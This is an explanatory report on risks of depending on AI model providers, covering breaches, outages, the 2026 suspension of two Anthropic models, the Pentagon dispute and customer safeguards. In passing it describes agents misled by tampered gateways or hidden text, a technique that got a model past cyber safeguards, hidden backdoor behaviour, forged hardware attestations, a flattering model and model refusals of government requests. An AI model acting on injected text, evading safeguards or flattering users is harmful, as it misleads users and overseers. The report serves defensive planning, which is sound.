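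### How far the attackers got

Attackers reportedly did not obtain weights or stored conversations in any of the three cases that involved a leading model provider. The table compares what they reached with the four assets that make a provider worth attacking.

| Case | Weights | Logs of prompts and answers | Access to customers' systems | Update channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Not applicable | Not applicable, though thieves took support-case text | Yes, through tokens | Not reported |
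| Mixpanel | No | No | No, only account details | Not reported |
| LiteLLM, Mercor and Mythos | Not reported, but outsiders used the model | Not reported at a model provider | Stolen credentials could open LiteLLM users' systems | Yes, for LiteLLM itself |
| Cathedral | No | No | Not reported | Not reported |

The separation between business systems and model systems therefore seems to have held at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Mixpanel case is weak evidence for this, because the attacker may never have tried to go further. The Cathedral case is better evidence, since its agents had apparently attacked Anthropic's own software for days. But Anthropic ended the test once it noticed, and a patient intruder might have used information in the Slack messages to plan a second step. Most statements about what the attackers did not reach also come from the companies whose reputations were at stake.

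In the Mythos case, by contrast, the contractor's environment was outside Anthropic's main systems but still offered a way to use the model. A provider that gives vendors access for testing or grading has extended its model systems to those vendors, even if it lists them in its accounts as ordinary suppliers.

Open-source components may be the most likely route around the separation, because engineers install them on the machines they use to build products. In May 2026, malware in a package called TanStack infected two OpenAI employees' devices, according to AI News' *OpenAI Confirms Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The malware exposed the certificates that OpenAI used to sign its apps, including ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex, and OpenAI replaced them. Phones and computers use these signatures to check that an app comes from its developer, so a thief with the certificates might be able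 to pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. The thief would still have had to get the fake app onto people's devices, whereas the SolarWinds attackers could deliver their code through the company's own update system.

The Cathedral test also suggests that attackers will pay more attention to obscure suppliers as attacks get cheaper.

### Gateways as a shared weak point

Organizations often install a gateway to depend less on one provider. But the gateway holds a key for each provider, so an attacker who breaks into it gets all the keys.

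Suppose a bank splits its work between two providers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a break-in. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 1 in 2,500. If all the bank's requests also pass through one gateway with a 1% yearly chance of a break-in, the chance that an intruder can see the work sent to both providers rises to about 1 in 100.

An intruder who controls the gateway may do more damage than one who only steals keys, because the intruder can read and change each request before it leaves and each answer as it comes back. If the answer is an instruction for an agent, the intruder can make the agent fetch a different file or send the file somewhere else. The bank might blame the model, since the provider's logs would contain a normal answer.

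If the bank runs the gateway on its own servers, it doesn't have to give its keys to another company, but the LiteLLM case shows that the shared risk remains. If 2,000 companies install the same tampered version and each stores keys for three providers, the attackers get 6,000 keys, even though no two companies share a server. Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel every Drift token for Salesforce in a day because they controlled the connection. But no single company controls 2,000 separate gateways, so each victim has to discover that it installed the bad version and then replace its own keys. A company that bought a product containing LiteLLM might not know it had a gateway to check.

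When one supplier hosts the gateway for all its customers, it can fix a flaw and help cancel keys for everyone at once. Until it does, one intruder may be able to read every customer's traffic to every provider. Companies that chose different model providers to avoid a common failure could then lose data in the same break-in.

Gateways also reduce some risks. A gateway that removes account numbers from loan files leaves less for a thief to steal from the model provider, and a security team can monitor one gateway more easily than dozens of separate applications. Whether a gateway makes a bank safer depends largely on how well the bank protects it and restricts what each stored key can do.

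## Losing access: outages, government orders and providers' decisions

A model can stop working for every customer without a security breach. An engineer may release a faulty change, demand may exceed the available chips, a government may forbid the service, or the provider may withdraw it. These failures cut off access but usually don't expose customers' files. Customers notice them at once, whereas a theft of logs can stay hidden for months. The cause determines what a customer can still use.

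| Cause | What stops | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in one model's servers | That model | The provider's other models |
| Fault in systems that a provider's products share, such as login | Most of its products | Other providers, and perhaps the same model through a cloud company |
| Fault at a cloud or network company | Every product that depends on it | Products that run elsewhere |
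| Too much demand | Some requests from most customers | Requests from customers who have paid for reserved capacity |
| Legal order against a model | That model, by every route | Models the order does not cover |
| The provider's own decision | A model, a type of use or one customer's access | Other providers' models |

### Two faults in shared infrastructure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item of data when it had only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

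CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20% of the loss.

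An Amazon Web Services failure began late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, in the company's Northern Virginia data centers. Two automatic programs that maintained the internet address of a widely used database service interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could no longer find the database. Amazon restored the address in less than three hours, but services that relied on the database had built up a backlog, and some could not start new servers. Full recovery took about 15 hours. The failure disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity, among many others.

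A bad update from a model provider is unlikely to require days of manual repairs, as CrowdStrike's did, because the provider can reverse it on its own servers. OpenAI did this with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Amazon's failure is a closer comparison because its engineers also controlled every machine involved. Even so, recovery took several times as long as correcting the original error.

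### Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's incident reports describe similar chains of events. On December 11, 2024, the company installed a new monitoring program across its systems. The program caused every machine to send heavy requests to the software that coordinates the servers, which overloaded it. Engineers needed the coordinating software to remove the program, so the overload also made it harder to fix the problem. ChatGPT and the API were down or badly impaired for more than four hours.

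On June 10, 2025, a routine operating system update caused many of OpenAI's model servers to lose their network connections. The disruption lasted more than ten hours. Ordinary maintenance or automation also triggered the CrowdStrike and Amazon outages.

On November 18, 2025, many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude because of a failure at Cloudflare, a supplier to both that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it used to recognize automated visitors, and the software that read the file failed. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours. A company that kept one chatbot as a backup for the other could have lost access to both.

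Providers and customers usually describe reliability as the percentage of time a service works. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

Hours lost per year = 8,760 × (1 − availability)

A service with 99.5% availability is down for about 44 hours a year, and one with 99.9% availability for about 9. If all 44 hours fell within the working day, staff would lose more than five working days. The percentage is the same for 44 one-hour outages, which an office can wait out, as for a single outage of almost two days, which could close a hospital's billing department.

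If two providers each had 99.5% availability and failed independently, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime came from outages at a network company they shared, both would be down together for at least 4.4 hours a year.

Actual uptime figures are harder to find, partly because a service can be slow or fail for some users without counting as down. Park and Shih (2026), in *Margin of Safety #48*, mention several AI customers who struggled with low uptime at some leading models. They give no names or percentages, and both work for a firm that invests in security startups.

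### When a provider withdraws access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, had been paying for that access, and its chief executive said it had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users had no part in this dispute, but they depended indirectly on Anthropic. They could switch to other models in the tool or supply their own Claude API key.

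Providers also retire old models to free up chips for new ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then brought it back for paying users after complaints. Software that used GPT-4o through the API kept working. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is plenty of time if switching models means changing one line of code, but it could be too short for a hospital that has to test a replacement on patient letters first.

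### The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

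The administration feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* adds that officials were reportedly worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Before the order, Anthropic had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

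Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the order gave no details of the concern, that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the technique worked on a narrow set of tasks. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall models over such findings, almost all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

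These tests make the published case for the order look weak, though Anthropic ran them and had an interest in the result. They also address only the Amazon report. If officials had firm evidence that a Chinese group was using Mythos 5, they had a stronger reason to act quickly than that report gave them.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations, reportedly more than 100, on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, that customers who used it through cloud companies had to wait longer. For customers who specifically needed Fable 5, the suspension lasted about 440 hours, ten times the yearly downtime of a service with 99.5% availability.

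No total for customers' losses is public. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that developers in India lost both models overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* of interruptions at companies that had built Fable 5 into their products, especially if their software automatically adopted the newest model. The losses were probably modest, because few organizations can rebuild important work around a model in three days and an older model was still available as a replacement. The same order a year after release would have disrupted far more finished products.

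Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing requirements allowed a switch to Opus 4.8. It also advised them to look for hidden uses of the suspended models, such as internal tools that forwarded requests to those models. A bank that had never chosen Fable 5 could still have lost a contract-review tool if the tool's vendor relied on that model.

Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The service notifies the user and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a software team that regained access could still have some of its requests handled by an older model.

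### The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

Four months before the suspension, the US government had tried to stop federal agencies and military contractors from using any of Anthropic's models. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, as Judge Rita Lin recounts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

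On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense. In early March the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A contractor that was satisfied with Claude could therefore lose access to it because of a disagreement between Anthropic and the government, the contractor's largest customer.

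Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. The federal appeals court in Washington took this argument seriously, citing the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The court also noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

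Judge Lin, in San Francisco, found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, so the company could not switch it off or enforce its restrictions remotely. She attributed one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. The two courts were partly discussing different dangers, because a provider that cannot shut down a model it has delivered may still have trained it to refuse some requests.

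The courts also reached different results. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with the company. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers that might commit sabotage, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors'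 work on those systems.

The department had planned for Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months while it changed suppliers. Constantin reports that in September the department's chief technology officer said about 90% of its classified AI work had moved and the rest should follow by the end of the month. So even a customer with enormous resources and a strong wish to leave needed more than six months. Classified systems are unusually slow to change, so a law firm could probably move much faster.

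In June, Trump issued a memo requiring AI vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that military personnel depend on. This protects the military from suddenly losing access to a model, but it could also delay an urgent security fix if the fix counts as a modification.

### When everyone switches at once

Backup plans that rely on switching to a rival provider are least dependable when the largest provider fails, because its rivals may not have enough spare capacity to serve its customers. Suppose four providers handle 40, 30, 20 and 10% of all requests, and the largest fails. If its customers turn to the other three in proportion to their size, each rival's load rises by two-thirds (40 ÷ 60). If the rivals can handle only 20% more than their current load, they can take on 12 of the 40 percentage points, and 70% of the displaced requests still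 fail. If the smallest provider failed instead, the others' load would rise by 11% and they could absorb all of it.

Automatic retries add to the problem. If a program repeats each failed request three times, one request can become four just as the rivals run short of chips. The rivals' existing customers then get slower answers or errors, even if they never used the provider that failed. Paying to reserve capacity avoids some of this.

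There is some evidence that an outage at one provider has overloaded others. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and Claude and Perplexity failed the same morning. Journalists suggested that users switching from ChatGPT had overloaded the other two services, but the main evidence for this was the timing.

In a second case, customers switched by choice. After the Defense Department dispute became public in February 2026, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps as some people left ChatGPT in protest. On March 2, Claude's website and apps failed for many users. Anthropic said demand over the previous week had been unprecedented and the API was still working. New users probably contributed to the failure, though this statement does not prove it.

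Both cases mainly involved people using chatbots. Business software can redirect its requests to a rival provider within seconds, which would give that provider much less time to add servers or limit new traffic. No public incident yet shows how the leading providers would cope with such a sudden shift.

### The outages of November 2026

Separate failures in the same week can look like a single event. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes well-publicized technical problems at seven large organizations between November 11 and 17, 2026.

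| Date | Organization | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant failed worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stayed grounded nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were late | A software bug that affected its hardware |
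| November 16 | United Airlines | Flights left late | A system outage |
| November 17 | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency | A classified internal network went offline | Scheduled maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. The companies also said they had no evidence of either, and Microsoft added that AI agents had not caused its outage. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

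Seven outages in a week are more suspicious if such outages are normally rare. If they happen independently at an average of one a week, a calendar week with seven or more should occur about once in 230 years. If the average is two a week, it should occur about once in four years. Nobody keeps a reliable count, and the number reported changes with public attention. National news would rarely cover trouble signing in to a hotel website, but it may do so a few days after flights stop across the country.

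The outages may still have shared some causes. In October, security researchers using AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, and organizations everywhere hurried to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the National Security Agency. One urgent alert can therefore cause outages at many organizations that share no provider, because they are all changing their systems in a hurry.

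## What customers can do, and what each measure costs

A second provider lets an organization keep working when the first one fails, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the same files. Suppose a hospital uses two model providers, each with a 2% chance of being down when the hospital needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

Now suppose the hospital sends the same patient letters to both, and each has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in. The chance that at least one leaks the letters is

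1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%

The second provider makes the hospital much less likely to lose access, but almost doubles the chance of a leak. A third would raise that chance to 5.9% and improve availability very little. If the hospital instead sent half the letters to each of two providers, the chance of some leak would still be 3.96%, but one break-in would expose only half of them.

The hospital can avoid most of this conflict with a tested standby, a second provider that is ready for use but receives sensitive data only when the first one fails. If the hospital uses the standby for two days a year and the standby deletes requests after 30 days, it holds patients' records for about 32 days a year. If break-ins are brief and equally likely on any day, the yearly chance of a leak from either provider is then about 2.2%. The hospital can test the standby with invented patient records for the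 rest of the year.

A standby still needs a contract, working connectors and enough reserved capacity. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, notes that a bank must complete a security assessment, data agreements and access controls before it can test a model on its own data. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control".

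### Sending less data

The cheapest protection is usually to send the provider only the data a task requires. An AI agent reviewing a loan application can compare a haulage company's accounts with the bank's lending policy without seeing the directors' passports. If the bank doesn't send the passports, hackers and dishonest employees can't steal them from the provider, and a court can't order the provider to hand them over.

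Masking goes further by hiding names from the provider. A program on the bank's servers replaces each name with a label such as "Director 1", keeps a private list of which label stands for whom, and puts the names back into the model's answer. Someone who steals the provider's logs gets the masked text but not the list. Masking doesn't protect against outages or altered models.

Masking programs also miss some names. If a program catches 99% of names and a file contains 100, there is a 63% chance that it misses at least one. Even if it masks every name, other details can still identify people. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and postal code could single out 87% of Americans.

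Hiding names may also make the answers worse. A model cannot check a hidden name against a sanctions list, and if the program labels the same director differently in two documents, the model may treat one person as two.

### Storing less, or holding the key

Zero data retention leaves an intruder little to copy beyond the data the contract still lets the provider keep, but it makes stolen credentials and misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can store monitoring logs in the customer's own cloud account, entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud company charges for storing and moving the logs, and the customer's staff have to investigate the warnings.

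If a provider has to store data, the customer may be able to hold the encryption key. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes two layers of keys. OpenAI encrypts the stored data with data keys, and the customer's key service encrypts those data keys with a master key that OpenAI never sees. When a user opens an old chat, OpenAI sends the encrypted data key to the customer's service, which decrypts it and sends it back so that OpenAI can decrypt the chat.

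A thief who copies only the stored data cannot read it. After a break-in, the customer can also disable the master key, which makes the data unreadable to everyone, including OpenAI. This usually takes up to an hour to take effect, because OpenAI's servers keep usable data keys in memory to save time.

Customer-held keys don't hide text while a model processes it, so an intruder who controls the live servers can read it. That intruder might also be able to open old chats the way the service does. Opening thousands of them would probably cause a jump in requests to the customer's key service, but the customer would have to notice it among the ordinary hourly spikes.

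The main drawback of customer-managed encryption keys is the added risk of losing data. If the customer loses the master key, OpenAI cannot recover anything encrypted with it, so one administrator's mistake could destroy years of work. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns that a customer cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it, and that the key protects only data written afterwards. On Anthropic's developer platform, a workspace with such a key must retain data, so it cannot also use zero retention. In June 2026, Anthropic excluded audit logs and data kept for less than 24 hours from the key's protection, and disabled agents' long-term memory in workspaces that used one.

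### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects text during processing. The hardware encrypts the model's memory with keys that the server's operator does not have. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which a customer's program can check before sending data. A hacker with full administrator rights over the server should see only encrypted text.

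Confidential computing can have little effect on speed if engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with and without this protection on the same machine. With it, a well-configured system processed about 1 to 3% less text in a given time, while standard software processed 30 to 40% less. Much of the larger loss came from encrypting the many small commands that the main processor sends to the AI chip. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times as long. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection works.

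Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices, shows that a careful design may need much more than confidential computing. *Private Cloud Compute* requires that nobody except the user can see the data, not even Apple's staff during processing, and that the servers keep nothing after they answer. In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, using protected hardware from NVIDIA and Intel. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, in addition to using confidential computing, Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system and requires proof from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Apple also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Users still depend on Apple, which decides what software their devices will trust.

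Two attacks published in 2025 show why such precautions matter. In the first, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), researchers placed a device between a server's memory and its slot. The Intel and AMD chips they tested encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so the researchers could match encrypted values with known ones. They extracted a key that Intel machines use to sign attestations and used it to make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup.

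The second attack, Battering RAM, also needs physical access, which maintenance staff at a data center might have. According to KU Leuven (2025), they could carry it out without leaving a trace. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says Intel's protection is not meant to stop such physical attacks, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for planning no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a real fix would require new encryption hardware inside the processor, and calls waiting for one unrealistic.

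Confidential computing protects well against remote hackers but poorly against someone who can open the server. However, a criminal could extract a signing key from a machine at home, break into a provider remotely and use the key to make an unprotected server look protected. A list of approved machines, such as Apple's, should stop this unless the key came from a machine on the list.

### Running a model in-house

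An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send its text to a model provider, so a provider's outage can't interrupt its work and the provider's staff and logs can't expose its text. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 could not have disabled a model on a hospital's own servers, although a government could still forbid the hospital to use it.

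The organization may have to accept a weaker model. The AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber ability. Hudson compared 288 models on test results published up to June 2026 and found open-weight models competitive or ahead in several areas of banking. Many of those results came from the models' own developers, who may choose flattering tests. A six-month lag probably matters little for summarizing letters but could matter a great deal to a bank trying to find its software flaws before attackers do.

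In-house models also have high fixed costs. Suppose a bank with 100,000 requests a day buys two servers for $400,000 each, one of them a spare, and replaces them every four years. If power and space cost $100,000 a year and four specialists cost $200,000 each, the total is $1.1 million a year, or 3 cents per request. A firm with a tenth of the traffic and the same staff and servers would pay 30 cents.

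Those four specialists have to patch the software, guard the logs and watch for intruders around the clock, which is a lot of work for so few people. If they defend the servers less well than a provider would, moving in-house makes a leak at that bank more likely, even though it reduces correlated loss.

The bank also depends on whoever published the weights. It can check that its copy matches the published file, but not whether the publisher built in hidden behavior like that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The publisher may stop releasing new versions. Attackers can practice attacks on the same weights without having to steal them.

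### Fixing the version and testing updates

Staying on a fixed model version gives a customer time to test a new one before relying on it. Testing matters because a model can get worse and still respond on time. Shelby calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a credit model whose decisions steadily worsen while every uptime monitor shows a healthy service.

The customer should run both versions on the same set of past cases with known answers. Suppose a bank's old version gets 900 of 1,000 loan files right and the new one gets 880. If the bank had tested them on different files, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With the same files, the bank can count how many results changed in each direction. If the new version fails on 40 files that the old one got right, and succeeds on 20 that the old one got wrong, chance alone would produce a split that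 uneven only about once in 70 times.

Models can give different answers to the same question, so the bank should run each case more than once. It should also decide beforehand how large a decline would make it reject the update or switch to its standby. Repeating the test every week can reveal faults in the provider's software, which can occur even if the bank stays on one version of the model.

Testing will almost certainly miss a hidden trigger phrase. Skilled staff must also write good test cases and keep them current, and the bank goes without the new version's improvements while it tests. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the bank can only postpone the change.

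### Narrow, short-lived permissions

An agent can do less damage if each of its access tokens gives access only to what one task requires and expires soon afterwards. Suppose a bank has 50,000 loan files and its agents review 200 of them in an eight-hour day. If each token lets an agent read one file for one hour, about 25 files are accessible at any moment. A thief who copied every active token could read those 25 files instead of all 50,000. Short expiry would also have hampered the Salesloft Drift thieves, who needed days to prepare.

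Shelby also recommends restricting where an agent can send data. If the loan agent can email only the credit committee's secretary, hidden text in a borrower's accounts cannot make it email the file to a stranger, though the text could still make it write a misleading recommendation. The system that issues the tokens also becomes a valuable target, because an intruder could use it to create new ones.

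These limits take work to set up, and agents will sometimes stop partway through a task because a token has expired or they can't access a file they need. Staff may respond by temporarily granting wider permissions, so someone has to check regularly that those permissions have been removed.

### Finding and testing a replacement model

A standby is useful only if its model can do the job. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, proposes using capability profiles to choose one. These score each model separately on different kinds of work. He sorted 452 public tests into 41 work activities, such as processing information, and linked the activities to 38 areas of banking.

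The scores use the Elo method, best known from chess. Every model starts with 1,500 points. Whenever two models have taken the same test, the one with the better result takes points from the other:

Points gained = 32 × *w* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, and the expected result is 0.5 if the two models have equal ratings. The weight *w* is high for tests that separate the best models, that many models have taken, and that recent models still take. A win over an equally rated model is worth 16 points on a test with full weight and 0.9 on an outdated test with a weight of 0.054. After 20 rounds, Hudson rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

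To choose a standby model, a bank can compare its current model's score for the relevant work with the highest score among other providers' models. The difference is an estimate of the quality it would lose by switching. A loss of 2 points may be acceptable for a week, but a loss of 10 might require staff to check every answer.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Hudson's score for loans and deposits averages two activities, judging quality and checking compliance with standards. If the current model scores 70 on quality and 66 on compliance, its average is 68. A replacement that scores 74 on quality and 58 on compliance averages 66, only 2 points lower, but is 8 points worse at compliance.

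The profiles are better for making a shortlist than for making a final choice. A model gets the same credit for winning a test by 0.1 percentage points as for winning by 20, and few public tests cover financial compliance. Scores for established models can also shift by up to about 2 points when Hudson updates the data, so a 2-point loss may mean very little. Hudson recommends testing the shortlisted models on cases written for the job.

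The bank then has to rehearse switching to the standby provider. Its staff can block access to the main provider for an hour, run invented loan files through the standby, and record how long the switch took and how many answers were wrong. The rehearsal might reveal an expired key or a connector that works only with the main provider's model.

### How a hospital might combine the measures

A hospital can decide which measures to pay for by sorting its tasks according to how confidential the data is and how long each task can be interrupted.

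| Task | Secrecy | Longest acceptable stop | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting patients' messages by urgency | High | 30 minutes | Main provider with zero retention. Nurses take over at once, and the standby starts if the outage lasts a day |
| Drafting discharge letters | High | One day | Open-weight model in-house. Doctors write the letters if it fails |
| Preparing bills | High, but names can be masked | Three days | Main provider with masked records, then the standby |
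| Answering visitors' questions about parking | Low | One week | Any provider, with no standby |

The hospital keeps the discharge letters in-house because masking would not hide the detailed histories in them well, and a slightly weaker model may be good enough if a doctor reads every letter. Sorting messages is harder because the messages are confidential and must be sorted quickly. If patients send 600 messages a day and a nurse can sort 30 an hour, the hospital needs 20 hours of nurses' time for each day without the model. Overtime could probably cover one day. An interruption as long as Fable 5's, about 18 days, would require two or three extra nurses every day, so the hospital also pays for a standby.

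The nurses have to sort some messages themselves every month to stay in practice. Shelby, writing about financial firms, warns that a firm can't fall back on manual work once it has cut the staff who did it or let their skills fade. He also advises adding up everything that depends on one provider. In this hospital, sorting and billing would stop at the same time, so its plan cannot count on the same employees to cover both.

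The last table compares the measures. "Worse" means that a measure increases the danger.

| Measure | Theft of stored logs | Intruder on live servers | Altered model or bad update | Outage or withdrawal | Misled agent or stolen token | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two providers with the same data | Worse | Worse | Helps if staff compare answers | Strong | None | Two contracts and two copies of the data |
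| Tested standby | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | Offers a way to switch | Strong | None | Contract, reserved capacity and rehearsals |
| Less data and masked names | Partial | Partial | None | None | Partial | Missed names and weaker answers |
| Zero data retention | Strong, with exceptions | None | None | None | None | Fewer features, and misuse is harder to detect |
| Customer-held keys | Partial | None | None | Worse if the key is lost | None | Possible permanent loss of data |
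| Confidential computing | None by itself | Strong, except against physical attacks | Partial, through attestation | None | None | Expert setup and slightly slower service |
| Open-weight model in-house | Depends on the customer's security | Depends on the customer's security | Partial, since the publisher could hide behavior | Strong against a provider's failure | None | Servers, specialists and possibly a weaker model |
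| Fixed version with tests | None | None | Partial | None | None | Test cases and delayed improvements |
| Narrow, short-lived permissions | None | Limits what an intruder can reach through agents | Limits the damage | None | Strong, but not complete | Setup work and interrupted tasks |

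## What regulators and other public authorities oversee

A bank can test its standby AI provider, but it cannot find out how many other organizations would switch to the same one on the same day. Providers keep their other customers' contracts confidential, and a software vendor may not reveal which model it uses. A financial regulator can require every bank to provide this information and combine the answers.

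Even a bank that knew about the concentration would have little reason to pay to reduce it. Suppose 1,000 firms use one provider, and each would lose $5 million in a break-in at the provider. Better security would cost $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 2% to 1%. Together the firms would save an average of $50 million a year, which is more than the security would cost. But each firm would save only $50,000, so none would pay for it alone. The provider could cover the cost by charging every customer $30,000 more a year, but customers usually can't tell whether security has improved.

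A failure can also hurt firms that never used the provider. If an outage stops one bank from sending payments, other banks that were waiting for the money may be unable to make their own. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), issued jointly with the other UK financial regulators, explains that such links can threaten the whole system even if every firm follows the rules. The regulators think a technical failure would most likely cause financial instability through a loss of confidence, since customers might withdraw money from unaffected banks. One of their examples is a widely shared AI model that gradually stops working as intended.

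### How the UK designates and tests critical suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier that UK authorities have placed under direct oversight because its failure could disrupt many financial firms. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Under the legal test in HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities depend on the supplier, and the number and types of firms that use it.

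The designation process takes about six months, including about three for the company to respond. If the regulators recommended designating a model provider in December 2026, the Treasury would probably do so around June 2027. Parliament does not vote on designations, and the Treasury can later revoke them.

| Time after designation | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| Within 3 months | Send the regulators a self-assessment, then a new one every year |
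| Within 12 months | Test whether its critical services could survive severe disruption, then repeat the tests at least once a year |
| Within 12 months | Rehearse its incident plan with a sample of customers, then do so at least every two years |

Each disruption test starts from a scenario in which something has already gone wrong. The regulators expect the scenarios to include the failure of an essential subcontractor, problems during a major update, and the loss or manipulation of data, for example by a malicious insider. The supplier chooses the scenarios, but the regulators can request others. The supplier must also report serious incidents, including thefts of customers' data that don't interrupt the service.

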